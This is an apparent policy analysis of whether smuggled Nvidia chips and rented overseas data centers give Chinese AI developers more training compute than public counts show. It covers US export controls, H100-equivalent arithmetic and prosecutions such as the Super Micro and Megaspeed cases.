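# Smuggled GPUs and Rented Overseas Data Centers as Hidden Inputs to Chinese AI Training

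## Export controls, AI chips and why unseen compute matters

Computing power for AI, usually shortened to compute, comes from specialized chips, and the US company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which of these chips may go to China. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) have still kept releasing models that trail the leading American ones by months rather than years. Most of the chips inside China were either bought legally or designed by Chinese firms. Smugglers have brought in others, and Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad. Developers seldom disclose smuggled or rented chips, so a model can look better than its developer's known compute should allow.

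### What a training run uses

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, chips run text through the model in small pieces called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore requires roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and in practice delivers perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s would complete the training in about 17 days.

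A published compute figure for a model's final training run can be accurate and still leave out much of the compute behind the model. Developers also spend compute on experiments, abandoned runs and generating training data, and they often use the same chips to train models and to serve them to users.

More compute usually gives a better model because the developer can spend it on more parameters, more text, or more practice on problems with checkable answers. The gains are fairly predictable, but they diminish. Each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so comparisons of compute use ratios. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire estimates that the compute used for a leading-edge training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. At that rate, a developer with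 twice as much compute as outsiders estimate would look about six months ahead of where they expect it to be.

### Adding up different chips

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be meaningful. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, and *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, are the main public counts of Chinese compute, and both use this unit. Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a thousand B200s make about 2,500 H100e.

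| Chip | Could Chinese companies buy it lawfully? | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | Until October 2022 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia A800 | Until October 2023 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | Until October 2023 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025; US restrictions ended in July 2025, then Chinese curbs | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H200 | From January 2026, with a US licence | about 1.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | No | about 2.5 |
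| Huawei Ascend 910C | Yes, a Chinese design | 0.77 |

The values for the A100, A800, H800, H20 and Ascend 910C follow from dividing ChinaTalk's H100e totals by its chip counts.

The H100e unit measures only arithmetic performance, so it understates how useful the H20 is for answering users. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100e. When a model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Speed therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which the H20 has a lot of. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than an H100 for this work. A company with many H20s can use them to serve its users and keep its stronger chips free for training.

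Measuring compute in H100e can also overstate a chip's performance. On paper, an Ascend 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well. Figures for domestic compute in H100e therefore probably somewhat overstate what Chinese developers can train.

### US controls from October 2022 to January 2026

The first broad rule, in October 2022, barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, including its successor, the H100. The rule measured how much arithmetic a chip could do and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, which matters when thousands of them work on one model. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and left the arithmetic capacity almost unchanged to make the A800 and H800, near-copies of the A100 and H100 that it could lawfully sell in China. ChinaTalk counts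 about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s sold there in the year before the Commerce Department closed the loophole, and attributes those sales to the rule's poor design.

The October 2023 revision set far stricter limits on arithmetic performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory). According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025 and sales stopped.

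In July 2025 the United States lifted the restriction, but China then curbed imports of the H20. McGuire argued that this was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic to get Washington to approve a better chip, because Chinese firms were so short of compute that any American chip would help them. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing then held back most of the H200s too, which counts against McGuire's reading unless the aim all along was a Blackwell chip. A simpler explanation for both refusals is that Beijing wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips.

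The H200 rule, which took effect on January 15, 2026, moved licence applications for the H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). It covers chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second times the bit length of each operation. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The B200 performs about 2.5 times as many, which puts its TPP far above the limit.

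The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample of the chips before they are shipped. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

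The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want chips such as the H200 outside China, which matters a good deal for offshore data centers. A Chinese firm could hope to own H200s in China, but in Malaysia it would probably have to rent them. Renting was generally lawful until a November 2026 rule began requiring licences for chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

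### H200 deliveries at the end of 2026

Few H200s have reached mainland China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing had begun to soften its position slightly. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training compute without giving up on self-sufficiency.

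H200 shipments stayed small. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips in August. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing preferred that they keep the hardware outside the mainland, and told companies they could ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs regime.

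Most of the chips are now in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Beijing had approved no large imports. Nvidia does not seem to expect this to change soon. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, reports that the company's outlook for the quarter that runs into January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-center compute in China.

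An allotment of ten thousand H200s could complete the 17-day run described above, but the stockpile is far larger. At about one H100e per chip, it exceeds all of China's earlier legal purchases from foreign makers, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 460,000 H100e.

Chinese companies have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). But Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) notes that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, which would be about 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

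### Four sources of compute

Chinese developers can use legally imported chips, domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Analysts are much more certain about some of these sources than others. A rough measure of this uncertainty is the width of ChinaTalk's 90% interval for each source, the range that its analyst is 90% confident contains the true value. The last column below divides the top of each range by the bottom.

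| Source | What reveals it | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Filings of Nvidia and its US rival AMD | 1.4 |
| Domestic chips | Company reports and share prospectuses | 2.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | Tender documents, project announcements, press reports | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | Prosecutions, investigative reporting | 7.0 |

Legal imports and domestic chips together make up visible compute. The sellers are mostly companies with a duty or a motive to publish their sales, and the main uncertainty is how to convert their chips into H100e. According to McGuire, TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some "domestic" chips therefore contain dies made in breach of the controls, but they still count as visible because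 estimates of Huawei's output include them.

Hidden compute consists of smuggled chips and rented capacity, and most of it does not appear in any public record. Smugglers have every reason to leave no trace, and cloud providers keep rental figures confidential. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would give a figure. ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties", yet the interval for rented compute is less than half as wide as the one for smuggling. The rental interval is probably too narrow. Its width depends on the analyst's guesses, which were a range for each known project and a multiplier for undiscovered ones.

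Smuggling and rental also differ in law. Moving a controlled chip into China without a licence breaks US law, though reselling it inside China does not break Chinese law. Renting the same chip in Malaysia was for years an ordinary business transaction that the parties had no duty to publish.

### The puzzle

Outsiders judge a Chinese model by estimating how much compute its developer has and comparing the model with what other developers have achieved with that amount. If the model does better, the difference is its apparent overperformance.

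A model can perform better than its developer's known compute would suggest for several reasons. The developer may have better methods, such as a more efficient design, cleaner data, or training techniques that get more out of each operation. It may have trained its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and so benefited from someone else's compute. It may have stolen code, trade secrets or a finished model. Or it may have used more compute than outsiders have counted. All of these could contribute to a single model.

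The effect of export controls depends on whether Chinese developers' progress comes mainly from using chips more efficiently or from having many more chips than the public record shows. If it comes mainly from efficiency, tighter controls will hold them back less than supporters hope. If it comes mainly from unseen chips, their results don't show that compute has stopped mattering, and the weak points are enforcement and the law on rental. McGuire argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and algorithms, and that compute is the only real American advantage. McGuire also notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, though a company can have fewer chips than it wants and still have far more than outsiders suppose.

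This report examines how far uncounted compute could explain the apparent overperformance. A large national total of smuggled and rented chips would not be enough to answer this. Hidden compute can explain a particular model's performance only if the developer had access to the chips, had them running before training ended, and used them for training or research rather than for serving customers.

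## What prosecutions reveal about smuggling routes

Criminal cases provide the most detailed public evidence on smuggled chips because investigators can get bank records, shipping papers, private messages and camera footage that journalists and statisticians seldom see. Since early 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought several cases over Nvidia hardware, and the American ones alone involve orders worth more than $3 billion. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, found the same route in four federal cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists the route's recurring features: companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

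Some court papers are stronger evidence than others. A criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement and is enough for an arrest. An indictment needs the approval of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is much stronger because the defendant admits the offence in court, which counts as a conviction. Most of the evidence below comes from complaints and indictments, so it is allegation except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

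### From purchase order to delivery

Diversion begins with an ordinary-looking purchase. Nvidia sells most of its chips through partners, including server makers such as Super Micro and Lenovo, which build the chips into complete machines to sell. A front company outside China, or a shell company inside the United States, orders from the server maker and hides the real customer. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in early December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer". Huang has an obvious interest in that account, but most of the American cases fit it. In those cases, the server makers' compliance departments had to judge whether the buyer was genuine.

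Before a sale, those departments ask who will use the machines. The buyer signs a certificate that names an end user outside China and states that the goods will not go to China. If the order is large, the seller may also want proof that the buyer has somewhere to put the servers. With a false certificate, prosecutors can prove that someone lied to a supplier even when they can't trace the chips to their final owner.

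The servers then travel to a third country, usually in Southeast Asia. The region has many real data centers, so a large delivery there may not look unusual. Along the way, handlers disguise the servers by changing the packaging or labels, or by listing them as more ordinary goods on the shipping papers.

After that, inspections are the main risk to the scheme. The manufacturer and the US Commerce Department can each visit a buyer and ask to see the machines, which may already be in China. One inspection in the American cases involved 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. In the largest case, prosecutors say the buyer's helpers filled warehouses with replica servers.

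Brokers connect smugglers to the customers in China. They pass on how many servers to order and where to send them. The customers' payments often go through companies in several countries. One of the most common pieces of evidence in these cases is a bank transfer from China to a firm that claims all its customers are in Singapore.

### Super Micro servers and "Company-1"

The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang from its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian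 firm, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. The servers often went from American assembly lines to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The chips included H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

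As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and ordered audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space. For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left for China. Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, moving labels and serial numbers onto them. Surveillance cameras filmed the two doing this.

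According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors expressly say that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China, a figure that covers only American-assembled servers and only the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. News reports often give the $2.5 billion purchase total as the value smuggled.

The true figure is probably well above $510 million, and the replicas are the best evidence for this. If thousands of them stood in for real servers that had gone to China, those servers would have cost at least several hundred million dollars, and they are unlikely to have all left in the same three weeks. But it would be careless to assume that every server Company-1 bought went to China, since prosecutors haven't said so.

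A separate case described below involved an order of 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, or about $230,000 each, and a B200 server might cost twice that. At eight chips a server, $510 million would buy about 18,000 H100s or 9,000 B200s. Because a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, either would be roughly 20,000 H100e. A developer with all of those chips could finish the first section's example training run in less than ten days. At the same prices, the whole $2.5 billion would buy about 100,000 H100e, around a fifth of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had bought legally from foreign makers. These conversions depend heavily on guessed prices, but they show that one scheme can be large enough to matter to a national estimate.

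On December 8, 2026, prosecutors widened the case with a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier charges, against Liaw, Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege that he paid for Nvidia servers on behalf of the Singapore data center operator Megaspeed and its customers, helped coordinate their shipment to China and used other companies as a front. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic notes that this appears to be the first time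 American officials have linked Megaspeed to smuggling, and that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement. Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful.

Much of the new indictment relies on text messages. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest of Justice Department and Associated Press material, gives the sequence of events. Super Micro put Megaspeed on a compliance hold around late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks, and Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, texting that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

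If the messages are genuine and complete, they are strong evidence of intent, because they show that an insider knew a check had worked and looked for a way around it. They are weaker evidence of volume, because a request to order 1,000 servers does not establish that the servers were built or paid for, let alone that they arrived.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty after the first indictment, Tom's Hardware reported. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story. The plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but it does not settle what Liaw knew or how many servers reached China. MLex's *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company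 receives subpoena* reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after the defence disclosed that Super Micro had received a subpoena. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the accused had deceived the company too, and its independent directors opened their own investigation.

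### Hao Global and the relabelled chips

The best-established American case is smaller. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the money came by wire from China. The department made the case public on December 8, 2025, the day of the Trump administration's H200 announcement.

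The Wire China reconstructed the transactions from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy about 7,000 chips from Lenovo, starting with 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was American, but the real buyer was a Shenzhen company that is not named in the documents. The boards went from North Carolina to New York, Singapore and Hong Kong. Lenovo has said that Hsu deceived it, and it is not accused in the documents of taking part. Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, reports that Hsu inspected the goods in person on November 12, 2024 and that the paperwork described them as "Computer Servers".

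For the second purchase, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order of 300 baseboards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Commerce Department agents stopped the first batch in Atlanta in February 2025. Covering Katy reports that batch as 32 chips, while The Wire China reports it as 32 baseboards, which would hold up to 256 chips. The Wire China's figure fits the order much better, since the 300 baseboards carried 2,400 chips, or eight each. Totals compiled from press reports can be off by a factor of eight if they confuse chips with baseboards.

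Hsu then turned to a network of warehouses around New York. According to the complaint against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Brooklyn businessman, workers there covered Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", on Gong's instructions. Investigators found five such shipments. They say some left for Canada described as "adapters", probably on their way to China.

In May 2025 a tip led agents to a warehouse in New Jersey, where they secretly removed the chips. The owners thought thieves had taken them. A person connected to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Benlin Yuan, who headed the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-center company, allegedly organized a team to inspect the goods before payment. The agents took the money, then detained the chips again when three trucks came to collect them. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Hsu faced up to ten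 years in prison and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026.

The ransom episode brought the people with a stake in the chips into a single group chat. They included staff of Fortune Global, of a Shenzhen logistics firm that appears to control it, and of Yuan's parent company, Beijing Asiacom. Asiacom's clients include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, so the case is within one business relationship of China's main AI developers, closer than most cases. But being Asiacom's clients is not evidence that any of these companies ordered the chips, and no one has alleged that they did.

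Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes this size are unlikely to supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or more chips that leading models need, but could supply research institutes or military users who run smaller simulations. Nvidia disputes the claim about military users, saying that China has plenty of domestic chips for such work. It also argues that no one could assemble a data center from smuggled parts, which come without support or repairs.

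Nvidia's argument is reasonable for loose boards passing through a New Jersey warehouse, but less persuasive for the Super Micro case, which allegedly involved smuggling complete servers bought in bulk from their manufacturer over two years. A cluster well short of a hundred thousand chips is still useful. Seven thousand H100s would need about 24 days for the training run that ten thousand complete in 17, and a developer could also use them for experiments.

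### Other American cases

A case in Georgia shows that headline values can mislead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes March 2026 complaints against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. According to the complaints, English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California manufacturer in October 2023. He placed the order, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. He allegedly certified that none of the servers were for China and paid over $20 million towards them in January 2024.

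None of the servers were delivered. English asked the manufacturer to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about the compliance review, and the manufacturer noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed. A second attempt in April 2024, for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company, also failed. In messages that investigators later obtained, Zheng warned Kelly not to mention China to possible partners and assured Kelly that no one could use their conversations as evidence.

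The complaints describe attempts to buy 1,250 servers, none of which reached China by this route. They show that routine checks can stop a large order when nobody at the seller is undermining them. The defendants' carelessness helped, and a better-prepared buyer might have passed the checks.

The Janford Realtor case is smaller still, but prosecutors give an unusually clear count of the chips that arrived. In November 2025 they charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled any property, to buy Nvidia chips. They allege that 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. By the conversion used in the first section, 400 A100s equal only 128 H100e.

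Payments gave investigators their lead in the case of ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. Agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both Chinese nationals, in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but received no payment from the firms it was supposedly exporting to. The money instead came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a single Chinese company in January 2024. This pattern is good circumstantial evidence of where the goods were going, but it does not show how many chips were shipped.

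Federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company in October 2026 for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Viviani (2026) also reports the accusation in *$300 million smuggling ring sent computer chips to China, DOJ alleges*. This is the most recent large American case outside the Super Micro affair. If prosecutors prove the alleged value, it will be nearly twice the size of the Hao Global case.

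### Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore's main case involves people linked to Aperia, a local cloud company. Prosecutors first charged three men in February 2025 with fraud rather than export violations, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines. They also charged four companies in July 2026 and another person in November 2026, in connection with 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, as training servers usually do, they contained about 7,300 chips. One defendant has pleaded not guilty.

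The choice of charge affects what the case can establish. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so its prosecutors need only prove that the accused deceived a supplier, not that any servers went to China. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that the authorities did not know whether that was their final destination. A conviction would therefore confirm the route from the false end-user statement to the transit country, but would not show where the servers went from there.

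Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 with illegally exporting high-end AI servers to China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story. The charge against an Nvidia employee qualifies Huang's account that leaks occur several customers removed from the company. This is also the second case, after the one in New York, in which prosecutors have accused a supplier's staff. If insiders did help, the number of orders that compliance departments reject is a poor measure of how well their checks work, because an insider can get an order approved.

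### Orders, deliveries and users

For any estimate of Chinese compute, the number of chips that arrived matters much more than the value of an order. The share of an order that prosecutors have traced varies enormously from case to case.

| Case | Ordered or attempted | Deliveries to China or Hong Kong that the papers specify |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million |
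| Hao Global | At least $160 million, about 7,000 chips | First consignment, up to 480 chips; some later chips probably via Canada |
| Thai orders (Zheng, Kelly and English) | 1,250 servers, the first 750 for $170 million | None |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | 400 A100s |

The third column gives minimums rather than best estimates. Prosecutors include the shipments they can prove most easily, and a plea agreement may settle a case before anyone has traced the rest. Documented deliveries in these four cases total perhaps 20,000 H100e, nearly all from the Super Micro case, and the actual total can't be much lower. That minimum depends on the $510 million figure, which no jury has yet examined.

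Prosecuted schemes are also a biased sample of all schemes. The American cases include buyers who wrote down their plans in group chats, copied the wrong people into emails or moved their goods past federal agents in Atlanta. A tip led investigators to the New Jersey warehouse. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told The Wire China that quite a lot of people seem to smuggle opportunistically, often alongside a legitimate trading business. Careful smugglers who buy and ship entirely outside the United States are harder for American investigators to catch. The number of prosecutions is therefore weak evidence about the number of schemes, because a rise could mean more smuggling or just more agents investigating it.

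Prosecutors seldom name the final users, which is the most serious gap for the question of overperformance. To convict someone of an unlawful export, they have to show that controlled goods went to China without a licence, and it makes no legal difference whether the chips were then used to train a language model. The buyers named or described in these cases are a logistics company, an unidentified firm in Shenzhen and a conglomerate with alleged military ties. In the Hao Global case, prosecutors also mention employees of an unnamed "China-based AI technology company" among the conspirators. None of the charges identifies a well-known model developer as the recipient.

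Finally, cases become public long after the alleged schemes begin. In the American cases, the delay was 14 months for Hao Global, 29 for Super Micro, and 34 for both ALX Solutions and the Thai orders. If that delay persists, schemes that started in 2026 will become public between 2027 and 2029. Court records can therefore provide some evidence about the chips available for Chinese models of 2024 and 2025, but very little about the chips used for the models that Chinese developers are releasing now.

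## Missing servers, the Chinese grey market and customs data

Outside the courts, journalists, research groups and statisticians have looked for smuggled chips in the inventory of a large Southeast Asian buyer, among dealers and in public tenders in China, and in customs records. Their evidence covers more chips than prosecutors have traced to China, but it is also easier to explain innocently, since a server missing from a supplier's records, for example, may still be in a warehouse in Malaysia.

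### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Super Micro case, is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts the number of chips at more than 136,000.

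Megaspeed grew quickly. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its present name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters explainer. Tom's Hardware describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud firm that set up its Singapore business with money from the Chinese government. Megaspeed reportedly bought its servers through Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. The purchases made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-center sales for a year, according to a letter published by Senator Cotton's office summarizing a New York Times investigation.

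Tom's Hardware reported that US officials noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers seemed able to hold. Comparing imports with data center capacity is a useful check because AI chips need a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 136,000 chips would need roughly 170 megawatts before cooling. If a company's disclosed data centers lack that much power, it must be storing some chips, using undisclosed sites, or sending chips elsewhere.

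The best-known discrepancy is in Nvidia's own figures. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found the count was 50,000 too low. Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips, so Nvidia counted only about 86,000 and either did not know about or did not report more than a third of them. That is a serious failure of record-keeping, but it does not mean that inspectors looked for 50,000 chips and failed to find them.

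If those chips did go to China, they would add 50,000 H100e to its computing capacity if they were all H100s, or 125,000 if they were all B200s. Even 50,000 H100e is several times the size of the first Hao Global order and could complete the example training run from the first section in under four days.

Nvidia's explanations have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. This implies that the first check was incomplete. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

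Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Blackwell chip, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list. They were worth about $787 million and come to about 44,000 H100e if each counts for as much as a B200. The Commerce Department has let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacements since the ban, but this delivery looks far too large for that. More likely, server makers or resellers supplied chips that Nvidia had already sold to them. If so, a customer banned by the chipmaker can still receive most of its deliveries for months.

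### Boxed chips and empty racks

Officials have inspected Megaspeed sites in at least three countries. In June 2025, Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the visit in a joint statement but did not disclose what the agents found. According to the Cotton letter, US officials also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a data center in Malaysia. At the time, those chips had not reached China and were not being used to train models.

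Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks that held no AI chips and appeared never to have been unpacked, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The source, a senior Indonesian official who asked for anonymity, alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

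There are reasons to doubt the official's larger claim. Malaysian records show that much of the hardware went to Malaysia. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 chips in complete servers would weigh about 800 tonnes, or several hundred private-jet loads. Bare chips would be much lighter, but if the racks were still packed, nobody had removed chips from them at that site. The racks could have arrived empty because the chips went somewhere else, or because Megaspeed had prepared a site for chips that never came.

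Reporters have also described a server made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte that turned up in Shanghai. If it came from Megaspeed's stock, it would be the most direct physical evidence that Megaspeed's hardware reached mainland China, but only for one server, which normally holds eight chips.

Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, and its inquiry covers six people linked to the company. Malaysian authorities have stepped up their own inquiries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In March 2025, well before the affair became public, Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship".

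### The blacklisting and the promised audit

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The related companies include Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian unit, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to sell these companies anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not state that any had occurred.

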